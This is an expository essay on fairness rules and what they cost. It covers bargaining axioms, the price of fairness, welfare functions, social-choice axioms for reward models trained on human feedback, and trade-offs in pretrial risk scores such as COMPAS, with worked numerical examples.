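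A's greatest possible gain is 30 and B's is 10. Each can have half, so this rule also gives them five hours each. The two rules give different results if A's treatment stops working after six hours. A's greatest possible gain then falls to 18, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each patient 62.5% of their maximum, which takes 3¾ hours for A and 6¼ for B. A loses 1¼ hours because the hospital lost options it would not have used anyway, which violates Nash's fourth axiom.

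No rule satisfies all five axioms, so the hospital has to decide whether the best outcome a patient could have hoped for should affect what the patient gets. I find it hard to see why it should in medical treatment. Considering the best possible outcome is more plausible in a negotiation, where people measure a concession against what they might have won.

With three or more people, giving everyone the same fraction of their possible gain can be wasteful. If A and B each get half, and only a third patient, C, can use a second machine, then limiting C to half as well leaves that machine idle when C could be using it. Max-min fairness avoids this by raising the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, so C gets the full benefit of the second machine. For two people, it gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

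People also use "max-min" for a rule that raises the lowest gain without first dividing by anyone's maximum. That rule would give A 2.5 hours and B 7.5, so that each gains 7.5 units. It breaks the axiom of independence of scale, because measuring A's health in different units would change how many hours each gets.

### How large the price can get

Bertsimas and colleagues introduced the price of fairness, the share of the greatest possible total that is lost under a fair division. Suppose two people share ten hours, and one produces 3 units an hour while the other produces 1. Giving all the hours to the faster person produces the greatest total, 30 units. Giving each person five hours produces 20 units, so the price of fairness is 33%. Dividing the hours so that each person produces 7.5 units gives a total of 15, and the price rises to 50%.

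They also proved upper limits on the price that depend only on the number of people, n:

- proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n
- max-min fairness: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

These limits have two main conditions. Everyone must have the same greatest possible gain, and any mixture of two achievable outcomes must also be achievable. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), which its authors revised in 2025, lowers the limit for proportional fairness wherever n is not a square number. These are the limits for 2, 10 and 100 people:

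| People | Proportional, 2011 limit | Proportional, newer limit | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

The newer limits are exact, meaning that some problem reaches each of them. Bertsimas and colleagues had already shown this for max-min fairness, and for proportional fairness when n is a square. Their example for 100 people is a communication network with ten links in a row, each able to carry one unit of traffic. Ten short-distance users need one link each, and 90 long-distance users need all ten. Serving only the short-distance users delivers 10 units. Proportional fairness gives each of them 0.1 units and each long-distance user 0.01, for a total of 1.9 units, a loss of 81%. The loss is this large because delivering anything to a long-distance user takes up capacity on all ten links.

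The actual price of fairness can be far below the limits. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites a 2014 result by John Dickerson and colleagues that the price is small in the standard model of kidney exchange, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors.

The condition about mixtures matters even for two people. If a course of antibiotics works only when a patient takes all of it, splitting one course between two patients helps neither, and the price of the equal split is close to 100%. Tossing a coin for the whole course makes mixtures possible on average. Each patient can then expect half of the greatest gain, and the expected total is as high as possible.

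### Why the hospital pays more

The prices of 33% and 50% in the machine example are far above the limits for two people because A's and B's maximum gains differ. Each hour that the hospital moves from A to B reduces the total gain by 2 units, so moving five hours loses 10 of the 30 units.

For unequal maxima, Bertsimas and colleagues' formulas give limits of 44.5% for proportional fairness and 40.7% for max-min fairness in this example. The newer paper gives 33.3% for both, which the five-hour split reaches exactly. For two people whose greatest possible gains are L and a smaller amount S, its limit for proportional fairness is

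½(1 − S/L)

whenever L is at least about 1.62 times S. The price can therefore approach 50% but never reach it.

A similar ceiling holds for any number of people. Proportional fairness gives each of n people at least 1/n of their own maximum, so the fair total is at least 1/n of the sum of the maxima. The greatest total can't exceed that sum, so the price of fairness is at most 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten people and 99% for a hundred.

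The rule that gives A and B equal gains has no such ceiling, because it doesn't adjust for each one's maximum gain. If A gained 99 units per hour instead of 3, the hospital would have to give B 9.9 of the ten hours, and the price of fairness would be 98%. A hospital that wants to "help the worst-off first" should therefore decide whether "worst-off" means having the lowest gain or the lowest fraction of one's maximum gain.

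### The dispute over the word "price"

Someone who cares about the worst-off patient instead of the total would measure losses against the most that the worst-off patient can get, which is 7.5 units. The equal division loses none of this, while the "efficient" division loses 100% of it, because giving A all ten hours leaves B with nothing.

A defender of the term can reply that the missing health is real no matter which theory of value one holds. When the hospital moves from ten hours for A to five each, A loses 15 units of health and B gains 5. Anyone who supports the move has to believe that 5 units for B are worth 15 for A. That may be right, since B would otherwise get nothing, but it is useful for the people who decide to see the trade-off in numbers.

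A more serious problem is that independence of scale implies that the units used to measure A's gains are arbitrary, yet the total depends on them. If the hospital counted A's gain as 1 unit per hour, it would still give each patient five hours, but every division would then total 10 units, so the price would fall from 33% to zero. Calculating a price therefore requires a common unit of welfare, but people may accept the axiom because they think there is no such unit. Those who think there is one have less reason to accept the axiom.

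*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* is roughly right about when utilities can be rescaled. When they only represent what people prefer, giving everyone the same maximum is harmless. When they measure something comparable, such as years of healthy life after a transplant, the decision-maker can't rescale them, and the limits for unequal maxima apply. A year of life is arguably the same unit for both patients, so a hospital that counts in years can measure the price of fairness. It should then defend the five-hour split directly, instead of relying on an axiom that treats the units as arbitrary.

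The greatest total may also be unachievable in practice. Bertsimas and colleagues began with air traffic control, where delays cost US passenger airlines about 10 billion dollars in the year to September 2008. Researchers had designed schedules that minimise the total cost of delays, but most were never used, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. If airlines refuse the efficient schedule, comparing a fair schedule with it overstates the cost of fairness. The fair schedule should instead be compared with the one they would otherwise have followed.

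### Maximising welfare instead

If the hospital values equality, it can include it in the objective. John Hooker recommends this for machine learning in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a position paper in Nerode and Liu's proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). Developers normally train a system to minimise a loss, a number that measures its errors. Hooker would have them instead maximise a social welfare function, which combines everyone's gains into one number and can give more weight to people who have little.

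One such function, alpha fairness, has a setting α that controls this weight. The decision-maker maximises

Σ u<sub>j</sub><sup>1−α</sup>/(1 − α),

or Σ log u<sub>j</sub> when α is 1. In the machine example, the results are as follows:

| α | A's hours | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Loss from greatest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| ½ | 7.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 17% |
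| 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 11 | 6.3 | 17.3 | 42% |
| Very large | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 50% |

Nash's rule is the row for α = 1. Someone who sincerely chose α = 1 would say that five hours each produces the most welfare, so they would not count the figure in the last column as a loss.

Hooker proposes this because the usual way to judge the fairness of lending or parole software, comparing rates between groups, ignores how much a decision matters to the person it affects. People also disagree about which rates to compare. A refused loan may mean a missed holiday for one applicant and a lost home for another, and a welfare function can account for this difference. Hooker adds that, in work with Violet Chen and Derek Leben, a suitable α could produce a desired degree of equality across several groups at once.

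That last advantage partly undermines the first. If developers adjust α until the groups' rates are close enough, they are still judging fairness by those rates and have to decide which ones to use. If they choose α on principle, they need a reason to prefer α = 1 to α = 2, and in this example the choice moves 1.3 hours from one patient to the other. They also have to put a number on what a loan is worth to each applicant. The approach doesn't supply these judgements, but I think it is still an improvement because it requires developers to state them.

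### Fairness as a limit

Thomas Nachbar, a law professor, thinks fairness should not be part of the objective. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, Nachbar (2021) treats it as a "side constraint", a term he borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A side constraint limits how people may pursue a goal but is not itself a goal. For example, farms exist to produce food, and the law can forbid certain unfair ways of producing it. A farm that complies has no further legal obligation to promote fairness.

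In Nachbar's view, American anti-discrimination law mostly works as a limit on how people pursue their own goals. A lender may not use race to decide who gets a loan, but may otherwise try to make good loans. The ban always takes priority over the lender's profits. Nachbar argues that a value with this kind of priority can't also be a goal to maximise, because every decision would then be about fairness and none about lending.

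This is a good argument against maximising fairness alone, but Hooker's function weighs equality against the total. The better objection is that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any protection in a welfare function, as it can with a graded penalty in a robot's filter. With α = ½, B gets only 2.5 of the ten hours, and would get even fewer if A gained more per hour. Few people would let a bank use race in its decisions, even if doing so greatly increased its customers' total gain.

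A hospital can use both methods. It might guarantee each patient two hours and then maximise the total. A would get eight hours and B two, for a total of 26 units and a price of 13%. Or it could apply a welfare function to the divisions that satisfy the guarantee, much as Hooker and Kim let utility decide only among actions that pass their other moral tests. The price is a reasonable consideration for whoever sets the guarantee, but a doctor who has to follow the guarantee can't break it because of the price.

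### Checking a learning method against axioms

Axioms can also expose faults in a procedure whose designers never considered them. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to score the preferred answers higher, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. When people disagree because they have different values, the reward model in effect counts their votes, so voting theory applies to it.

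The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

1/(1 + e<sup>−(r(a) − r(b))</sup>),

where r is the score. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested this method against two requirements. Pareto optimality, the voting version of "no waste", requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model can express that ranking, the scores must produce it.

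They assumed that the score is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that the Bradley–Terry model then fails both requirements, as does any similar method that minimises a convex loss, which covers the usual choices. These methods give wrong results for some people and answers, but not necessarily all.

A small example shows how this happens. Four people rank four answers, which differ in detail and politeness. Three of them give detail a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 2. The fourth dislikes detail and gives it −2, and gives politeness 1. The last column shows the scores from fitting a linear Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons:

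| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Three people's score | Fourth person's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.65 |
| X | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 0.97 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four people prefer X to Y, but the reward model gives Y the higher score. The model also breaks the majority requirement, because weights of 1 and 2 would produce the majority's ranking of W, X, Y, Z.

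The model is wrong because it uses the size of a majority to measure the size of a gap in quality. W beats Y by three votes to one, and Y beats Z by the same margin, so the fitting process pushes those two gaps toward being equal. W and Y differ only in detail, while Y and Z differ in both features, so the gaps can be equal only if politeness has zero weight. The unanimous vote for X favors a larger weight on politeness, but X and Y are so similar that it has little effect. The fitted weights are about 0.65 for detail and 0.35 for politeness, although all four people give politeness the larger weight.

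A linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair of answers can satisfy majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues proved that every such rule violates Pareto optimality in some cases. They propose a rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that satisfies both requirements. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the answer with the most wins among those the linear model can still place there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

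### How much the failures matter

Real reward models are large neural networks, not weighted sums of two features. Ge and colleagues argue that the last step of such a network is usually linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. Their argument holds if those features are fixed, but developers often train the earlier layers too, which gives the model more freedom than the theorem allows.

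Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if every answer can have any score and the data are complete, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by the Borda count. This eighteenth-century voting rule ranks an answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. It never contradicts a unanimous preference, so the failure with X and Y disappears, but it can still contradict a majority.

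Suppose three people prefer answer K to answer L and two prefer L to K, so K wins. Now a developer adds M, a slightly worse paraphrase of L. The three rank the answers K, L, M, and the two rank them L, M, K. Suppose an answer gets a point each time a person prefers it to another answer. Then K has 6 points, L has 7 and M has 2, so L moves ahead of K, although nobody has changed their mind about K and L.

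I'm not sure that contradicting the majority is always a fault. L is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people put K last, and many voters would call L the better compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe this preference for broadly acceptable answers and the old complaint that it favours bland ones. But L won only because somebody paraphrased it, which is hard to defend. The problem is common in practice because a language model asked for several answers to one question often rewords the same answer.

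Ariel Procaccia and colleagues turned this into an axiom, under which adding a near-duplicate should barely change the other answers' scores. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), work from 2025 showed that developers can satisfy it by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss, so they could keep most of their existing training method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) addresses Ge and colleagues' two requirements with an algorithm for linear models that also works on incomplete preferences. On artificial and real data, the algorithm violated the requirements less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model did. This is weaker than a guarantee, but it comes from the kind of data developers have, whereas Ge and colleagues' proofs assume that everyone ranks every answer.

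Halpern and colleagues point out that good scores also don't guarantee good answers. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. The gap of 0.03 between Y and X hardly matters when β is 1, but when β is 100 it favours Y by a factor of about 20, even though all four people prefer X. One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, named after Nash's work on games rather than his bargaining axioms. It trains the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, without first reducing those choices to a single score for each answer.

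## What fairness rules cost when decisions rest on predictions

A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial has only a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, whereas a hospital dividing machine time between two patients may know fairly well what each will gain. Under any rule, the judge will detain some people who would have harmed nobody and release some who will commit violent crimes. Fairness constraints on such decisions mostly concern how detentions or mistakes are distributed among different groups.

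Judges across the United States use risk scores to help them make decisions about defendants. One program, COMPAS, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white ones.

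In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) tested the same scores for calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended. A 7 therefore meant about the same risk in both groups, but black defendants who did not reoffend were still much more likely than white ones to have a high score. Both findings are correct, and simple arithmetic shows how they are compatible.

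### Why the conditions clash

Take two groups of 100 people. In one, 50 would reoffend if released, and in the other 20 would. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are reoffenders:

| | Group with 50 reoffenders | Group with 20 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Other people flagged | 20 | 8 |
| People who would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
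| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who would not have reoffended. Here it is four times as high in the first group as in the second, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in each.

In general, let p be the share of a group who would reoffend, t the share of those reoffenders whom the program flags, and v the share of flagged people who would reoffend. Then

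false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that if v is the same in two groups and p is not, the groups can't have both equal false positive rates and equal shares of reoffenders caught. To cut the first group's false positive rate from 40% to 10% with v still at 60%, the program would have to flag only 15% of that group's reoffenders. Or it could keep flagging 30 reoffenders but flag only 5 other people. Then 86% of flagged people in that group would reoffend, against 60% in the other. A judge would have to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

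Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration, an equal average score across groups for people who would not reoffend, and an equal average score across groups for people who would. No scoring method meets all three, apart from special cases. If scores are probabilities, the reason fits in a few lines:

1. Let x be the average score of people who would not reoffend, and y the average score of people who would.
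2. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its actual rate of reoffending, so (1 − p)x + py = p.
3. Rearranged, this is (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).
4. With p at 50%, x must equal 1 − y. With p at 20%, x must be a quarter of 1 − y.
5. The same x and y can do both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the scores predict everyone's behaviour perfectly.

The conditions can also all be met if both groups reoffend at the same rate. Otherwise the designer has to give up at least one, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

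### One threshold or several

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked what it costs to insist on a fairness condition. They first needed an objective, which they call immediate utility:

u = E[Yd − cd].

Here E means the average over all defendants. Y is 1 for someone who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 for anyone else, and d is 1 if the court detains the person and 0 if it doesn't. The constant c is the number of violent crimes that detaining one person must prevent, on average, to be worthwhile. Someone who sets c at 0.4 thinks it is barely worth detaining five people to prevent two violent crimes.

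The court can't see Y and has only an estimate of each person's risk r, so the formula becomes E[d(r − c)]. Detaining someone adds r − c to the total, which is a gain only if the risk is above c, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds c. Group membership doesn't appear in the formula, so the same threshold applies to everybody.

Suppose the court must satisfy statistical parity, which means detaining the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the court does best to detain the riskiest people in each group. If one group contains more high-risk people than the other, its cut-off must be higher.

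Equal false positive rates, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call predictive equality, also require a separate threshold for each group. Their proof uses a swap. Suppose a rule detains ten people with a risk of 0.2 and releases twenty people from the same group with a risk of 0.6. On average, eight people in each set would have harmed nobody, so the court can release the ten and detain the twenty without changing the group's false positive rate. This prevents 12 expected crimes instead of 2. Some swap like this improves any rule that isn't already a threshold within each group.

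If a court uses different risk thresholds for black and white defendants, it may release a black defendant and detain a white defendant whose risk is the same, which conflicts with treating individuals equally. American courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A single threshold avoids this legal problem, but each group's detention rate then depends on how risk is distributed within the group.

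### The bill in Broward County

To measure the trade-off, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants. They counted anyone arrested for a violent crime within two years as a reoffender. Because COMPAS scores are coarse, they trained their own model, leaving out race. It rated a random reoffender as higher risk than a random non-reoffender about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race didn't improve the model's performance.

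Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share whom COMPAS scored at 5 or above. The researchers then compared the best rule under each constraint with the best rule for safety alone, averaging over 100 random splits of the data:

| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
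| Statistical parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" defendants are those the court would have released if it had considered only safety. The court detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants, and under statistical parity about 51 of those 300 would be low-risk people detained in place of riskier ones. The rise in violent crime is relative, so 100 violent crimes by released defendants would become 109.

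The last constraint in the table costs least because it lets criminal history account for part of the difference between groups. Its cost depends heavily on which factors someone accepts as legitimate. If every factor counted as legitimate, the constraint would rule nothing out and cost nothing.

Aiming only at safety would also produce racial disparities in detention. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

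### Who bears the loss

A smaller example shows who bears the losses, which the table of averages doesn't. Group A has 40 people with a risk of 0.6 and 60 with a risk of 0.2. Group B has 10 people at 0.6 and 90 at 0.2. Detention carries a penalty of 0.4, so detaining a high-risk person gives a net benefit of 0.2 and detaining a low-risk person gives a net loss of 0.2.

Without a fairness constraint, the court detains the 50 high-risk people, who make up 40% of group A and 10% of group B, for a total value of 10. Under statistical parity, detaining the ten riskiest people in each group has a value of 4. Each further pair consists of a high-risk person from A and a low-risk person from B, whose values cancel out, so the total stays at 4 until the court has detained 40 people in each group, and then it falls. The price of fairness, by the measure used for dividing goods, is 60%.

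Several versions of parity are worth exactly 4, but they affect different people:

| Detained in each group | Change in expected crimes | Change in people detained | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +18 | −30 | Victims of the 30 high-risk people from A who go free |
| 25 | +6 | 0 | 15 low-risk people from B, and the victims of 6 more crimes |
| 40 | −6 | +30 | 30 low-risk people from B |

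The formula can't distinguish between these versions because it adds everything up, but a supporter of parity who is worried about group A should care a great deal which one the court adopts. When the court detains 40 people from each group, it detains the same people from A as before and achieves equality by detaining more people from B. People in A benefit only if they would have been victims of the six crimes this prevents. When the court detains only ten from each group, 30 people from A go home, but if people mostly commit crimes close to where they live, members of A also suffer most of the 18 additional crimes.

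Requiring equal false positive rates also frees nobody from group A in this example. Under the single threshold, the rates are 25% in A and about 5% in B. According to the formula, the best way to equalise them is to keep all 40 detentions in A and detain about 19 low-risk people from B. That is worth 6.25, so it loses less value than parity does, as in Broward County. A court can meet a condition that only compares groups by helping one group or by harming the other, so anyone who wants fewer detentions in A has to ask for that directly.

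### When the cost is large and when it is close to zero

If the number of detentions is fixed, each swap a fairness constraint forces releases a higher-risk person and detains a lower-risk one instead, which raises the expected number of crimes by the difference between their risks. In the version with 25 detentions per group, 15 swaps with a difference of 0.4 add 6 expected crimes. If the risks had been 0.41 and 0.39, the same 15 swaps would have added 0.3.

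The loss from a fairness rule is therefore large when the groups' risks are distributed very differently and the model separates people sharply. It is close to zero when the distributions are similar near the cut-off or the swaps involve people with nearly equal risks. Equal average risk doesn't guarantee a small loss. A group with 20 people at 0.6 and 80 at 0.2 has the same average as a group with everyone at 0.28, but a threshold of 0.4 detains 20 people from the first group and none from the second.

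A 2021 study by Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani examined programmes that allocate limited help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the selection to make it fairer between groups and found a negligible loss of accuracy. This may be because, when a programme has few places and many people have almost the same score just above and below the line, swapping some of them has little effect on accuracy.

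They also equalised something less demanding, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches in each group. A perfect model satisfies that condition automatically, but it can satisfy statistical parity only if the groups have the same rate of need. When the rates differ, parity forces it to select people it has correctly predicted not to be in need. So the results from 2017 and 2021 don't contradict each other. Each depends on the constraint, the cut-off and the population, so neither is a general fact about fairness and accuracy.

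### Arrests, crimes and later effects

One objection to the Broward figures is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will look riskier than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

This can change the answer completely. Suppose that in the example with groups A and B, police miss half of the violent crimes that the 90 low-risk people in group B would commit. Their real risk is then 0.4, so detaining one of them prevents exactly as much harm as it causes. Detaining 40 people from each group is now worth 10, the same as detaining only the 50 people with high scores. Parity therefore no longer reduces the benefit of detention, although a calculation from the recorded data would still show a 60% reduction.

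Corbett-Davies and colleagues take the objection seriously but think it matters less for violent crime, which police are less likely to overlook. They cite work by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp reporting that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is consistent with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. This is a reasonable defence of the cost estimates, but not of the calibration result, because the 60% and 61% include arrests for minor offences.

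Another objection is that immediate utility omits later effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that, after a long history of under-investment in minority communities, offering loans preferentially to minorities might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth. Jail also has lasting effects, since a detainee may lose a job or a home.

But this objection doesn't automatically support parity. In the version with ten detentions per group, 30 fewer people go to jail and the rule loses 6 compared with the optimum. Valuing each person kept out of jail at another 0.2 would offset that loss. But if that extra value applies to everyone, c should have been 0.6, detaining even a high-risk person gains nothing, and the right response is to release more people from both groups. Long-term harm supports different thresholds only if detention causes more of it in one group, for example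 because so many parents in one neighbourhood are already in jail.

The formula also uses the same c for everyone. Detaining the only carer of three children does more harm than detaining someone who lives alone, and a judge who knows this may have good reason to depart from the score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept such discretion as long as it doesn't introduce bias.

### Looking for a better model

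A court should also check how accurate its present model is before accepting that fairness reduces the value of its decisions. Suppose a court uses a model to detain 50 people from group A, 40 of them high-risk and 10 low-risk, but the model misses all ten high-risk people in group B. These decisions have a value of 6. With a better model, the court would detain the ten high-risk people in B and release the ten low-risk people in A. The value would rise to 10, and the gap between the groups' detention rates would fall from 50 percentage points to 30.

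Two models can also make the same number of mistakes about different people. A court or lender can then choose the model whose mistakes fall more evenly, without losing accuracy. In the Broward study, a standard statistical model predicted slightly better than COMPAS, which suggests there was some room for improvement.

Once the risk estimates are as good as the available information allows, the threshold theorem applies, and a rule that departs from the single threshold results in some loss. In the example, moving from rates of 40% and 10% to equal rates would still mean a loss of 6. Searching for less discriminatory models is worth doing first because it is the only step that doesn't have to leave anyone worse off.

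Detecting deliberate discrimination requires looking inside the model, because calibrated scores can conceal it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. The court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%, and 20% of each group reoffend. For black defendants, the official uses prior arrests to assign risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%. For white defendants, he ignores prior arrests and gives everyone 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, since the share of people who reoffend at each score matches that score. But the court detains some black defendants and no white ones. The researchers found no evidence that any organisation had done this on purpose, though carelessness could have the same effect.

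Changing the available decisions may help more than changing the model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention supervision in the community as an alternative to jail. Suppose supervision prevents half of a person's expected crimes and costs a quarter as much as detention. Supervising all 200 people in groups A and B would prevent 30 expected crimes at a cost of 20, for a net benefit of 10. This matches the best result the court could get with detention, and it treats both groups identically. However, 140 people who would have harmed nobody would have to report to a supervisor, though this is a much smaller imposition than jail.

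### Checking COMPAS with a solver

Everything so far rests on counting decisions. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, state fairness as axioms instead and check COMPAS and a loan model with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. They combine standard deontic logic with the operators □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". A system counts as fair if it doesn't consider sensitive attributes such as race. Three of their axioms are:

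- Ethical(x) → □Fair(x)
- Biased(x) → ¬Ethical(x)
- ¬Fair(x) → Biased(x)

From the last two they derive ◇¬Fair(x) → ◇¬Ethical(x). If a system is ever unfair, it is unethical at that time.

Some of Priya and Rao's other axioms are harder to accept. One implies that a system is ethical if an external program explains its decisions. If a bank attached such a program to a biased loan model, the model would be ethical by this axiom and unethical by the axiom about bias, so the two axioms would contradict each other. Another axiom is that a system which keeps learning will eventually lose its bias, both in training and in use. Priya and Rao use it to prove that bias from training will eventually disappear in use, but that claim is already part of the axiom, and whether it is true of a real system has to be measured.

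They then wrote five properties for each system and reported these results:

| System | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | It may assess people with prior offences; people it labels as reoffenders can appeal | It assesses people without using sensitive attributes; it doesn't label people because of sensitive attributes; it doesn't label people who have no prior offences |
| Loan model | It decides every application; it approves people with a good income or credit score; people it rejects can appeal | It treats similar applicants alike; it doesn't base decisions on sensitive attributes |

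The failures are less damning than they sound because the formulas don't mean what the English does. To connect the formulas to the data, Priya and Rao translate "the system considers sensitive attributes of this person" as "this person is African-American" for COMPAS and as "this person is female" for the loan model. These translations describe the person, not what the program considers. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, and this check couldn't have detected it if it did.

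They also translate "the system assesses this person" as "this person reoffended" in the property about assessing people without sensitive attributes. The version they show for Z3 omits the obligation operator, which leaves the claim that everyone who isn't African-American reoffended, and a single white defendant who didn't reoffend makes that claim false.

The ban on basing loans on gender goes wrong in a different way. It has the form ¬P(η → δ), where η means that the applicant is a woman and δ that the bank approves the loan. Unpacking it takes three steps:

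1. ¬P(η → δ) is equivalent to O¬(η → δ), by the definition of permission.
2. An if-then statement is false only when its if-part is true and its then-part is false, so this is O(η ∧ ¬δ).
3. It therefore ought to be the case that the applicant is a woman and the bank turns her down.

The property applies to every applicant, so it requires the bank to have only female customers and reject them all. By the same reasoning, the COMPAS property about sensitive attributes requires every defendant to be African-American and unlabelled.

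A pass can be just as uninformative. The duty to decide every application is written O(δ ∨ ¬δ), which means the bank ought to approve the loan or not approve it. Standard deontic logic makes every tautology obligatory, so a bank that discarded all its applications would also pass, because not approving a loan satisfies the formula.

The requirement to treat similar applicants alike is better, because it compares people. But it counts two applicants as similar if their incomes and credit scores differ by no more than a set amount. Suppose the limit for credit scores is 10 points, and the bank has applicants with equal incomes and scores at every 10 points from 800 down to 500. If it lends to the first, it must lend to the second, and eventually to the last. Any bank with a cut-off within that range would fail the requirement, even if it had no information about gender. The formula doesn't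 mention gender, yet Priya and Rao read the failure as a sign of gender disparity.

They state that they check recorded decisions, not the workings of a model, and that their results aren't findings about systems in use. Drechsler and Plump cite the work as showing that ethical principles can be represented formally and verified, but it shows only the weaker claim that a solver can process such formulas.

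### What a proof could add to a statistical test

It would be more useful to check that the bank makes the same decision about any two applicants who differ only in gender. If engineers encoded the loan program rather than a table of its past decisions, a solver could check every such pair, while a statistical test covers only a sample. If the check failed, the solver would return a specific pair of applicants, which an engineer could investigate and a rejected applicant could show to a court.

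Most of this advantage disappears when the solver is run on a table of past decisions. It then does what anyone could do by going through the rows of a spreadsheet, and its result doesn't extend to the next applicant.

Even a proof about the program itself would not settle the main dispute about COMPAS. Race isn't an input, so it would be easy to prove that changing only a defendant's race can't change the score. Black defendants would still have a high false positive rate, which can be found only by counting cases. That rate arises from factors such as prior arrests, which are more common among black defendants in Broward County.

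Logical formulas that apply to every case are also poorly suited to rates. Batzorig and colleagues observe that deontic methods give yes-or-no verdicts. For statistical parity, this loses most of the information, because gaps between groups of one and 22 percentage points both break the rule. Hooker avoids the problem by using logic only for general ethical principles and his welfare function for group fairness.

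### Fairness as a matter of what an agent knows

*Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023) defines what it would mean for a planning agent to act fairly over a series of steps. Unlike Priya and Rao, Belle doesn't test a system against data. The logic distinguishes what is true from what the agent knows, written K, and describes how each action changes both.

One definition captures fairness through unawareness. A plan satisfies it if the agent achieves its goal without ever knowing that any particular person is male, so ¬∃x K Male(x) must hold at every step. An agent that approves loans for two employees without looking up their gender passes, but it may fail if it looks first. An agent also fails if it can deduce that an applicant is male, for example because it knows he went to a boys' school.

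Classifiers that predict outcomes from data have no obvious counterpart to this, because they don't represent knowledge separately from truth. But the definition covers only what an agent can infer with certainty. A prior arrest makes it more likely that a defendant in Broward County is black but doesn't prove it, so an agent that relied heavily on arrests would still count as unaware of race. The formula also doesn't stop the agent from knowing that someone is *not* male, so a designer would have to add that condition.

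Belle's version of statistical parity shows how much depends on probabilities. It requires the agent to know that all men get the loan and that all women get it:

K(∀x(Male(x) → Loan(x)) ∧ ∀x(¬Male(x) → Loan(x))).

Everyone in the example is either male or not, so this amounts to knowing that everyone gets the loan. A bank that lends to 40% of men and 40% of women satisfies the usual condition but not this one, which a bank with limited funds could never satisfy. Belle says that probabilities are left for later work and that the definitions are only loosely inspired by those in machine learning.

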